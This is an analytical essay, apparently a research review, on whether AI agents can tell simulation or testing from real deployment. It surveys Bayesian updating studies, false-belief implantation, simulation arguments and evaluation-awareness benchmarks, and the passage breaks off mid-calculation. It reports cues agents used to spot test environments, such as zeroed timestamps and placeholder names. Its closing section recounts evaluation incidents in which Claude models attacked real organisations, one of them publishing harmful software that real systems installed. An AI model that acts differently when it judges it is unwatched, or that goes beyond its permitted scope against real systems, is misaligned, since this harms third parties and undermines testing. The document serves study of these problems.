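The *sim-to-real gap* is the performance a robot loses when it moves from its simulator to the real world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define it as an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in reality. A common remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which engineers randomly vary the simulator's friction, masses, lighting and other properties during training. No simulated world has to match reality exactly, as long as the policy learns to handle a range of conditions that includes or resembles the real ones.

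The best-known example is OpenAI's robot hand. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a network trained entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a cube with humanlike fingers, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The training procedure automatically widened the range of simulated physical conditions as the network improved. The real hand then solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble needed 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20% when it needed 26. It could also keep working, at least for a while, with a rubber glove on or with two fingers tied together, though training had included neither.

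The network's weights stayed fixed while it did this, so any adaptation came from its memory of what had just happened. OpenAI tested this in simulation by erasing the memory or changing the physics partway through a run. The hand slowed down and then recovered its speed as the network gathered new information.

The hand is clear evidence that a trained network can adjust to a world it has never been in, but the kingdom agent would need to make a larger adjustment. The hand had to discover how slippery its cube was, a problem it had met in thousands of versions during training. It could adapt well without representing at all the fact that its former world was artificial.

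Moving robots out of simulation is still hard because, according to the review *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025), simulators leave out physical effects and simulated sensors differ from real ones. Liu and colleagues argue that software agents have the same problem, because developers train and test them on clean benchmarks and then release them into settings with typing errors, near-duplicate tools, failed connections and hidden fees. They cite a study in which users asked models, in different languages, to operate software tools. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English instructions to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and the error rate of Qwen3-Next-80B, a smaller open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but entered Chinese words where the tool accepted only English.

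In these cases the models had little trouble understanding what they read, but they failed to adjust a habit that had worked when the instructions and the tools were in the same language. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers randomise training and testing conditions for software agents too. Their work is a research agenda, so it does not show that the hand's success would carry over to them.

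### How well language models weigh evidence

A language model can state its beliefs as probabilities, so researchers can compare its updates with those that Bayes' rule requires. Ilanyan and Jain did this with two-player poker in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (ICLR 2026). They compared 1,084 of a model's beliefs about its opponent's hand with two calculations, one that used only the cards and one that also applied Bayes' rule to the opponent's actions.

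The model's beliefs were closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions. It changed its beliefs as the opponent acted, but the changes were three to six times too large and almost uncorrelated with the strength of the evidence (correlation about 0.06). It gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. However, the model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is older and smaller than the leading models of 2026, so we can infer little about them from this result.

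*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports a much closer relation between evidence and updates. The test varied the signs of a patient's breathing problems and asked a model to estimate the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. When signs of worsening went from subtle to strong, the model revised its estimate by a larger amount in 99.93% of cases, compared with 97.58% for signs of improvement. The model still reacted more to signs of worsening than to signs of improvement, so its updates could go in the right direction and increase with the strength of the evidence without being correctly balanced.

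Filbry and colleagues gave models harder calculations in worlds they could not have seen in training. For each test, their program ProteinWorld generates a new set of protein classes, properties and experiments, all with invented names and random probabilities. Models that answered without first reasoning generally broke Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models could compute the exact probabilities and stay consistent over more than ten observations. When they could write and run code, they came close to the right answer even on problems with no exact solution.

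This is the strongest evidence here that a language model can update correctly about an unfamiliar world. But Filbry and colleagues gave the model a complete list of protein classes and the starting probabilities. The agent from the kingdom would have to think of the possibility that it had left a simulation, judge how likely that was, and work out what it should expect to see if it had.

Models have more trouble when they must judge the strength of real evidence for themselves. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 published experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Half the hypotheses were true. The score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better and always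 answering 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not do significantly better than always answering 50%.

These two models still tended to rank true hypotheses above false ones, and on average they updated in the right direction when given evidence for or against a hypothesis. But their updates were larger than the results justified. The worst model in the study, a version of Qwen3 that answered without reasoning, made updates about eight times too large.

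Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 with a scoring rule that gives its best score to accurate probabilities. One of the trained models made updates of almost the right size. They also trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. The model remained calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities still matched how often hypotheses were true, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not carry over. They caution that calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses were true in every area. On this evidence, training can improve how a model handles uncertainty outside the training subjects, but the model still needs to know which observations matter in a new subject.

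An agent would also have to keep updating long after moving to the real world. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that LLMs playing strategic games made approximately Bayesian updates in the early rounds but worse ones as play went on. In the early rounds, the updates that researchers read from a model's internal states were closer to Bayes' rule than those the model stated in words.

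### Evidence that agents see and do not use

In the poker and biology tests, researchers explicitly asked for a new probability. An agent that moves into the real world gets no such request, so it has to notice by itself that an observation is relevant to its beliefs.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in AI agents that do scientific work. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight areas, with tasks such as identifying the ions in a solution or recovering the layout of a hidden electrical circuit. For a sample of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in the agent's record with a category such as hypothesis, test, evidence or update. On 25 records that people also labelled, the model's labels agreed with theirs about as well as their labels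 agreed with each other.

In 68% of the records, an agent obtained a result and then ignored it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26% of the records and never updated a belief in 71%.

The Science News article *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. This makes the result sound worse than it is, because the figure is a share of all the records, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents changed their minds when they should have. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of records overall, but that includes routine work, where going on to the next step may do little harm. They ignored evidence in 82% of the records of routine work, but still did so in 60%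 of the records of tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring how agents respond when evidence contradicts them. In 68 of the runs it examines, all of which went wrong, something contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. Agents acted on the contradiction in only 7 of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. Because all the runs contained errors, the count leaves out cases in which an agent caught its mistake early enough. When agents did respond to trouble, they typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The kingdom agent would do the same if it switched to a different spell each time one failed.

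In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which step of the reasoning fails. They built 60 artificial organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Seven language models could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and see how the organism changed. Each model then had to name the fault and propose a change that would make the organism healthy again.

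The models were better at curing than at diagnosing. Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but found the fault in only 55% of them. A change further along the chain of genes can compensate for a fault without revealing it. An agent could likewise get by in our world by learning that spells fail and bridges work, while holding a false theory of why.

Lack of evidence explained few of the errors. The available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms. Where experiments could separate the true fault from an alternative that initially fitted, the models ran at least one that did so in 91% of sessions, but they diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, a model tested a suspected gene in three ways and each result favoured the true fault over that gene, but after 14 more experiments the model still named the gene as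 the fault.

Gogleva and colleagues then replayed recorded investigations with different amounts of help. When they showed a single result together with what each of two possible causes predicted, six of the seven models almost always chose correctly and revised a contradicted hypothesis. The models scored 88% to 100% when given a complete record of experiments with the predictions included. Without the predictions, their accuracy on the same records fell to 51% to 74%.

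The models therefore struggled mainly to work out what they should expect to see under each hypothesis, which an ideal Bayesian would know immediately. The kingdom agent might have to work out what stars, coins or strangers would be like if its old world were a simulation, which is probably harder than predicting the activity of a few genes.

The models also mistook uninformative results for evidence. When two causes predicted almost the same outcome, the models usually picked the one whose prediction was numerically closer to the result, even though the predictions differed by less than the measurement error. An agent that left a very faithful simulation would meet many such observations, and it might treat accidental differences as signs of where it was.

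### False beliefs from training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave language models false beliefs and tested how firmly the models held them. This is the closest experiment to raising a mind on false premises. In their most effective method, *synthetic document finetuning*, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents for each false claim, including news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B further on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

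They implanted 24 claims, one at a time. Some were false but plausible news stories, such as a golfer refusing to join a new league. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant contradicted basic science, including the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

Most of the beliefs affected related tasks and persisted when challenged. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, well above the usual 350°F, used the higher temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and the belief also influenced its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Models generally kept such beliefs when told that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also kept them through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed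 out contradictions, and sometimes tried to persuade that model to adopt them.

Thinking for longer made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens (fragments of text) before answering. It sometimes considered both the true and the false temperature, then chose the false one. It rarely reversed a view it had settled on early in its reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current reasoning training doesn't encourage models to criticise their deeply held beliefs.

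The beliefs that contradicted basic world knowledge were much more fragile. The model that believed in inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. A likely explanation is that training on forty thousand documents did not revise all of the model's related knowledge, which still supported the true law. A baking temperature has few consequences for other beliefs, while the law of gravity is tied to orbits, tides and much else the model had read about physics.

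This result may not be encouraging for an agent that leaves a simulation with absurd beliefs about our world, because Llama learned about the real world before it learned the falsehoods. For an agent from the kingdom, magic is part of basic world knowledge, and the claim that it has lived inside a computer contradicts everything else it knows. Even if it came to believe that true claim, the belief could be fragile.

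Attempts to give models new beliefs through the prompt, without changing their weights, suggest the same conclusion. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, prompted models used false claims in their work but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training models to absorb facts from a prompt strengthens these beliefs, but not enough to withstand repeated objections. A kingdom agent that read about our world might act on what it had read, then return to its old beliefs when something seemed to support them.

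The comparison is limited because these prompts contained falsehoods the models had good reason to doubt, and the debates offered arguments instead of new observations. An agent in the real world would keep seeing things that contradicted its old beliefs. Its makers could also train it further on real data, and in these experiments further training changed beliefs more deeply than prompting did.

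### Whether revision improves with capability

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests models from five families and finds that larger models and those with higher scores on standard benchmarks update more consistently with Bayes' rule. Recent reasoning models succeeded in ProteinWorld, which fits that trend. In both studies, though, the researchers set up the question for the model.

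Gogleva and colleagues built organisms that can be used to test how well models interpret evidence separately from how well they collect it. When models ran their own experiments on the 43 organisms where evidence could rule out an alternative, the worst model diagnosed 9% correctly and the best 58%. When all seven models read the same records, taken almost entirely from sessions by Claude Opus 4.6, the range was 37% to 77%, so even the best misread about a quarter of the records. Better models apparently gain a good deal from collecting more useful evidence, which would also help an agent after it moves to the real world.

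Slocum and colleagues report that synthetic documents implanted beliefs more effectively in larger models, so size does not make a model harder to mislead through training. Capability in this sense makes a network better at absorbing whatever its training contains, and it might absorb beliefs from a simulation as readily as from the real world.

An AI's existing knowledge can also conflict with new evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked agents 18 questions about the activity of genes in individual cells, then altered the data to support a different answer. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 followed the altered data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. They could answer 83% of the questions correctly without any data, so they could often rely on what they already knew. A careful scientist might also distrust one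 dataset that contradicts established biology, but in most of the runs where agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate of the three models on the original data, but it scored highest on a combined measure of accuracy and response to changed evidence, with 56% against 35% for Opus 5.5 and 31% for Sonnet 5. Part of its lead came from cases where evidence was missing and it changed its answer without reporting the gap. Across all six agents in the study, including two that ran GPT-5.6 models, more accurate agents tended to respond less to changed evidence. This tendency was not statistically significant, but it still counts against assuming that a more capable model will follow new evidence more readily.

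Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless labels in the ten questions about particular genes. The Claude agents followed the altered data in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could analyse the evidence, but their knowledge of the named genes had apparently made them less likely to follow it. An agent from the kingdom might therefore learn quickly about computers and cars, about which it has no old beliefs, and more slowly about rivers, illness and kings, which it thinks it already understands.

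## Whether the agent can tell that it has left

An agent might learn quickly about cars and computers without learning that they are real. The optimistic argument depends on the real world giving the agent strong evidence that it has left its simulation. But even the agent from the kingdom, which has no cars, could see a street full of them and conclude that its makers have moved it to another simulation.

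Learning how a world works is different from learning that it is the real one. An agent could predict traffic, prices and the weather as well as anyone, and act successfully on its predictions, while wrongly believing that all of it runs on a computer. The mistake would be in its *self-locating belief*, which is a belief about where or who one is in the world. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not show that the agent would correct this mistake, because the theorem covers only forecasts. If two hypotheses lead to the same forecasts, an agent can forecast perfectly and still not know which one is true.

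### Evidence that fits both worlds

Suppose the agent from the kingdom assigns a 99% probability to still being in the kingdom, 0.9% to being in another simulation built to look like Earth, and 0.1% to being on Earth. Its cameras then show a busy street. This sight is a million times more likely on Earth, or in a copy of it, than in the kingdom.

The probability that the agent is still in the kingdom drops to about 0.01%, while the probability of the simulated Earth rises to about 90% and that of the real Earth to about 10%. The agent has made a large and correct update about the kingdom, but the odds between the two Earths are still nine to one. The street is equally likely on either Earth (a likelihood ratio of one), so those odds still depend only on the agent's prior.

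Actual simulations have flaws. Suppose the simulated Earth would show the agent an obvious flaw on 10% of days, and the real Earth never would. A single flaw would prove that the agent is in a simulation. Each flawless day multiplies the odds that it is on the real Earth by about 1.11, so if those odds start at nine to one against, they become even after about 21 flawless days. If flaws appear on only 0.1% of days, this takes about 2,200 flawless days, or six years. If the simulation is perfect, the agent never learns anything about which Earth it is on, however long it waits.

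Looking for flaws is a better way for an agent to detect a simulation than to confirm that it has left one. A flaw may reveal a simulation in a moment, but an agent in the real world can only go longer without finding any.

### Counting simulations

If the prior decides, the agent needs a way to choose it, and one way is to count. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001) applied this method to people. Bostrom assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and that a technologically mature civilisation could run vast numbers of *ancestor simulations*, detailed simulations of its own history with conscious people in them.

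Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach this stage, *g* the fraction of those that choose to run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, then

share of people like us who live in simulations = (*f* × *g* × *N*) / (*f* × *g* × *N* + 1)

Suppose 1% of civilisations become able to run ancestor simulations (*f*), 1% of those do so (*g*), and each of these runs a million (*N*). Then *f* × *g* × *N* is 100, and 100 out of every 101 people like us live in simulations. Bostrom argues that since people cannot tell from the inside, each of us should treat this share as our own probability of living in one. Because *N* could be enormous, the share can be small only if *f* or *g* is tiny. He concludes that either nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can run such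 simulations, or almost none of the survivors run them, or we almost certainly live in one. He does not claim to know which is true, and suggests giving the three possibilities roughly equal probability.

An AI system has less to guess about, since it may know that its makers run simulations. But when it estimates the odds that it is in one, it should count only situations that look like its present one. Suppose a model's makers have tested it in a million simulated situations and people have then put it to a billion real uses. If all of these look alike, the model should favour real use by a thousand to one. For rare or dangerous tasks, simulations may outnumber real uses. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks for which people probably don't yet use these models. A model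 given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic its surroundings.

Bostrom thinks that discovering we live in a simulation should hardly change our predictions about tomorrow, because ordinary study of our world would still be the best guide to how the simulators set it up. The agent on the simulated Earth is in the same position, so its skill at prediction shows little about whether it thinks it is in a simulation.

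Simulation arguments differ in how they treat the details of what an agent sees. Some start from an accepted account of the world and count the observers in it. Suppose the account is that the agent's makers ran nine simulated kingdoms with magic and then moved one agent to the real world, which has no magic. Nine of the ten worlds are simulations, but an agent whose spells fail knows that it is in the real one. The same reasoning seems to work for small details. If no simulation in the account contained the newspaper that the agent is now reading, the agent can infer that it has left the simulations.

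Reading a newspaper doesn't settle whether the agent has left, since anyone can write a newspaper for a simulation. A better argument compares whole accounts of the agent's situation instead of counting observers within one. For any account in which the agent reads the newspaper in the real world, there is a similar account in which its makers wrote the newspaper for another simulation and the agent is reading it there. An agent that knows its makers have built many simulations has reason to take the second account seriously. But the argument doesn't give that account a probability, because it leaves open how alike two accounts must be to deserve similar prior probabilities.

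### Copies that cannot tell themselves apart

Counting is better justified when the agent knows that the copies exist. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Elga imagines that Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, with the same memories and experiences, and the duplicate is reading the same message. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, so he has good reason to surrender.

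Elga's principle applies to *centred worlds*, which are possible worlds with one individual and one time marked in them. Each centred world therefore describes a complete predicament. An agent following the principle assigns equal probability to two predicaments if they belong to the same possible world and feel exactly the same from the inside.

To support it, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Whatever the result, they then make a duplicate of Al, who will wake up in the same state of mind as Al.

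1. When Al wakes, he should give heads a probability of 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he then learned that he was Al, he should still give heads 10%, because the researchers make the duplicate either way.
3. Suppose he learned instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He should again give heads 10%.
4. "Tails and I am Al" and "tails and I am the duplicate" must therefore be equally probable, since each is nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al". Tails has 90% in total, so each gets 45%.
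5. "Heads and I am Al" then gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al's probability of being Al is 45% + 5% = 50%.

Elga defends the third step with a version in which the coin decides who wakes up, Al if it lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. He says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. Critics have called this circular, because someone who thought he was more likely to be Al would treat waking up as evidence of heads, so only those who already accept even odds would find the step convincing. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more generally that such principles usually rest on confusing risk with uncertainty. Under risk we have grounds for particular probabilities, whereas under uncertainty we may not. Dr. Evil's case arguably gives him no grounds for choosing 50%.

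Even if the principle is sound, it applies only when a real copy of the agent and simulated copies all exist and are in the same state. It doesn't apply to an agent that merely wonders whether its surroundings are fake. Elga calls it absurd to think that you are as likely to be a brain in a vat with your present experiences as to be living your ordinary life, because the two situations belong to different possible worlds. The principle also doesn't apply to past simulations that the agent remembers and can distinguish from the present.

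Language models can come close to this. They often start a conversation with no memory of earlier ones, much like another of Elga's characters, who wakes twice in the night and has forgotten the first waking by the second. Some tests also nearly duplicate real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed personal details and everything after a chosen user message, and had a model write the next reply. In one comparison, GPT-5.4 replied to messages from conversations it had already handled in real use.

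The model received nearly the same text twice, once from a person and once in a test. If nothing in its input differed, Elga's principle would assign 50% to each possibility, and a more intelligent model could do no better. Williams and colleagues also measured *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to judge that it is in a test. Models showed far more of it in traditional tests than in these reconstructed conversations, where the rates were similar to those in real use.

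### What a very capable agent could check

A test can resemble real use this closely when the model sees only a page of text. Faking a world that an agent can explore and change is much harder. Williams and colleagues met a small version of this problem when they simulated tools whose results depended on the state of outside systems.

Some people doubt that anyone could fool a superintelligence for long, because a simulation runs on a computer in a larger world and so has less room and computing power than that world. The real world may be the first place large enough to contain a believable explanation of how the agent and its makers came to exist. Invented worlds also tend to have arbitrary rules and traces of their inventors, such as signs in a language that nobody there could have developed. If a powerful agent intervened in something like a stock market, the simulation would have to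 produce believable reactions from a huge number of people.

In the example of the two Earths, a more capable agent would find flaws in the simulation on a larger share of days, so it would need fewer flawless days to become confident that it had left. Its makers could try to falsify the results of its checks, or even its memories of them, but they would have to keep doing so as the agent got better at combining facts that looked harmless separately.

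This argument is good for any simulation people could build soon, but weaker for simulators with vastly greater resources, who could in principle create a world as large and orderly as ours. An agent also can't reasonably demand a complete explanation of its origins before it accepts a world as real. By that standard, we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation, because nobody can fully explain why the universe exists.

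However, the agent from the kingdom only has to find out whether it now shares a world with its makers, and large differences in size and computing power are evidence for that. Even if our own world turned out to be a simulation, the agent would still have left the kingdom and joined them.

The argument also assumes that the agent is suspicious enough to check. It might not be, because developers may train future models mostly on *synthetic data*, which is generated by computer programs rather than recorded from the world. If only 0.1% of what a model has seen comes from the real world, it may have no reason to single out the hypothesis that it is in a simulation different from our world.

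Others reply that such a model must be good at making sense of unfamiliar situations to perform well on real problems, and that working out whether it is in a simulation is another such problem. Developers could perhaps keep the model from working this out by limiting it to a narrow subject such as pure mathematics, but even then it might learn a good deal about itself from theorems on statistics and machine learning.

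The reply is persuasive about what the model could work out if somebody asked, but it is less clear whether the model would consider the question unprompted. The scientific agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often ignored results relevant to a question they were already working on.

### How well models tell tests from real use

Measurements so far mostly concern whether models can recognize tests, which only partly overlap with simulations. A company can test a model on real systems, and a model can train in a simulated world where nobody is assessing it. Still, a model that can tell tests from real use has some of the ability an agent would need to recognize that it has left a simulation.

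Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 746 records of chats and work by AI agents, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to 12 models and asked whether each record came from a test, using up to five questions chosen to suit each model. A record's score was the share of answers that it came from a test.

The main measure is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

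We can convert these results roughly into likelihood ratios if we assume that the underlying evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. The evidence from a typical test then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for a result of 0.76 and about 4.5 for a result of 0.89. Evidence of either strength would be useful to a model that started at even odds but could not overcome a prior of a hundred to one.

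Joe Needham and colleagues built an earlier benchmark of this kind in 2025. Li and colleagues give its best results as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that the best model remained below a simple human baseline. The two benchmarks use different records, so the small rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is weak evidence that newer models are improving. The comparisons within each company's model family are better evidence.

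An agent in the middle of a task would probably do worse than the models in the benchmark, which read each record from the outside and were usually asked questions that mentioned the possibility of a test. Li and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on what a model would notice by itself. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which the researchers did not check.

Models also relied on accidental cues. When Li and colleagues compared records that all came from real use, every model rated those that Claude Opus 4.5 had helped produce as the most like real use. The identity of the AI system in the record explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, mainly because of the system's writing style, when it should have explained none. An agent that has just left a simulation might similarly judge whether its new surroundings are real by superficial features it associates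 with reality.

The wording of a question can matter just as much. On two sets of test records, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the task, but it did so about nine times in ten when asked where the same records came from. Both answers are defensible, since one of the sets consists of realistic professional tasks that somebody has turned into a test. But they make it hard to say whether GPT-5.4 "believes" that it is looking at a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

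Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activity of six models. For each model, a classifier separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. The models therefore carry some information about the difference, but this result doesn't show that they use it when deciding what to do.

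Telling a model that it is in the real world may not convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes models that were told in their instructions that they were in real use, but still put the probability of being in a test at 15% to 55%. The study suggests that the style of the prompts gave the test away. A model could also reasonably give such a statement little weight, because the designers of a realistic test would include the same statement. For the same reason, the makers of the agent from the kingdom could not settle the matter by telling it that it had arrived in the real world.

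Training can also make a model more likely to suspect that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. If a model still expects tests this strongly in the real world, it will need equally strong evidence to conclude that it is no longer in one.

### What agents write down

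Removing the signs of simulation that agents mention does not always remove their suspicions. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put AI agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat with a crew of four, to test whether hostile messages could persuade an agent to switch it off. In early trials, agents worked out that the habitat was a simulation, and Habdank had to make it more believable.

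The agents had noticed that the equipment read zero on their first shift, as if it had never run. Sensor timestamps counted up from zero, the crew had placeholder names, and two readings in the same shift could have identical timestamps. One agent identified the simulation software from its sensor names and reporting conventions. Habdank ran the habitat for 24 simulated hours before each agent took over. Habdank also switched the timestamps to calendar dates, gave the crew the names of living astronauts, and made the clock advance slightly whenever an agent used a tool.

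After these corrections, the agents used the words "simulation", "simulator" or "simulated" in their reports in only 3 of 672 episodes, and in those 3 no agent claimed to be in a simulation. Someone with only the reports to go on might have concluded that the agents now took the habitat to be real.

Some models also returned a record of their reasoning, which may be a summary. The table shows the number of episodes in which this record contained a word such as "simulation" during the first six shifts, before any hostile message arrived.

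| Model | Episodes with recorded reasoning | Episodes with a simulation word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 1 (3%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 140 | 11 (8%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69 | 14 (20%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 25 (34%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 72 | 54 (75%) |

The words appeared nowhere in the agents' instructions or tool results, so the agents introduced them. In 52 of the 54 Grok 4.7 episodes, the agent first used one during its first shift, while getting to know the habitat. That looks more like a strong prior than a conclusion drawn from flaws noticed over time, although some flaws may have remained.

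These counts are still only a rough guide to belief. An agent might write "simulated" when it thinks about a model of the equipment, or recognise a simulation and never mention it. We also cannot compare all the models, because GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no reasoning.

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, sorted such remarks by what the agents doubted. Their agents worked in a simulated company and negotiated in a workplace chat over who would do which task. An AI judge examined the reasoning of 350 agents and flagged 140 as aware, or possibly aware, that they were being tested. Only 38% of the sentences that led to these flags treated the world as artificial. Many of the others accurately described the agent's situation within that world, for instance that it was an AI system and became active only when an event occurred.

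This left 90 agents (26%) that suspected a test, meaning they treated the people, the data or the whole situation as constructed. Another 38 (11%) noticed only simulated mechanics. Most of their remarks were about the clock, which moved forward each time an agent used a tool.

The two kinds of remark came largely from different models. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 agents that suspected a test, while two GLM models accounted for 30 of the 38 that noticed only the mechanics. One GLM agent calculated that it could let four minutes pass by checking for messages about 48 times. It used what it had learned about time but did not question whether the people in the chat were real. If its makers moved it to a real office, it might notice that time now passed even when it did nothing, and change how it waited without asking why time worked differently.

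## Cases in which models took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026, several AI models got from a test network onto the real internet without anyone planning it, and two of them kept treating what they found there as a simulation. These cases are relevant to the fourth premise of the optimistic argument, that nothing in the agent's training favours keeping the old belief.

The models were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems, often with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must find a secret piece of information in a made-up network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding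 between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

Anthropic published this report in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model got into the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, a single run from January. A search of about 481 million records had found no others as serious.

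| Model | Signs that its surroundings were real | How it read them | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 (one run) | Another organisation's machine, with a person's private data on it | Took it for part of the exercise, apart from a brief doubt | Carried on until the run ended |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A live company website with hundreds of user accounts | Recognised in every run that the company was real; in two, reasoned that it must be part of the exercise | Did not stop on that ground in any run |
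| Mythos 5 (one run) | Real web addresses, barriers against automated sign-ups, outside computers installing its software | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation | Published harmful software, which 15 real systems installed |
| Research model (one run) | Genuine security certificates and, much later, the name of a real company | Concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, and later that the company was real | Broke into one outside system, then stopped |

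Only Mythos 5 and the research model took the internet itself for a simulation. The Opus models mostly made the different mistake of thinking that the organisations they reached were part of the exercise. Anthropic found no step in the early Opus 4.6's reasoning that described the surroundings as simulated, but 87% of the steps treated the targets as part of the exercise.

### What the calendar date showed

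Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". According to Anthropic, it then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, which confirm a site's identity, and because the computers showed the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. Mythos 5 never revised this conclusion. When security companies' scanners began to install its software, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

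The date was actually weak evidence that the internet was real. A model's training data end at some point, and people use the model for months or years afterwards, so in real use it should expect to see later dates. The designers of a staged test might leave the clock alone or set it to a date of their own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a date after the end of the training data has a probability of 0.95 in real use and 0.5 in a staged test. Then

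likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9

The date is 1.9 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. If the prompt had led a model to start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, the date would have lowered those odds only to about 52 to 1. Mythos 5 could therefore have read the date correctly and still believed it was in a simulation.

Misinterpreting the date has a much larger effect. The year 2026 suggests a staged test only to a model that thinks it is still the year its training data ended. A model that is certain of this might give the later date a probability of 0.01 in real use, to allow for a faulty clock. The likelihood ratio is then 50:1 in favour of a staged test, and the odds of a simulation rise from 99:1 to 4,950:1.

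A model may also be unsure how much time has passed. Let *q* be its probability that no time has passed since its training data ended, and keep the probability of the date in a staged test at 0.5. The date is neutral when

0.95 × (1 − *q*) + 0.01 × *q* = 0.5

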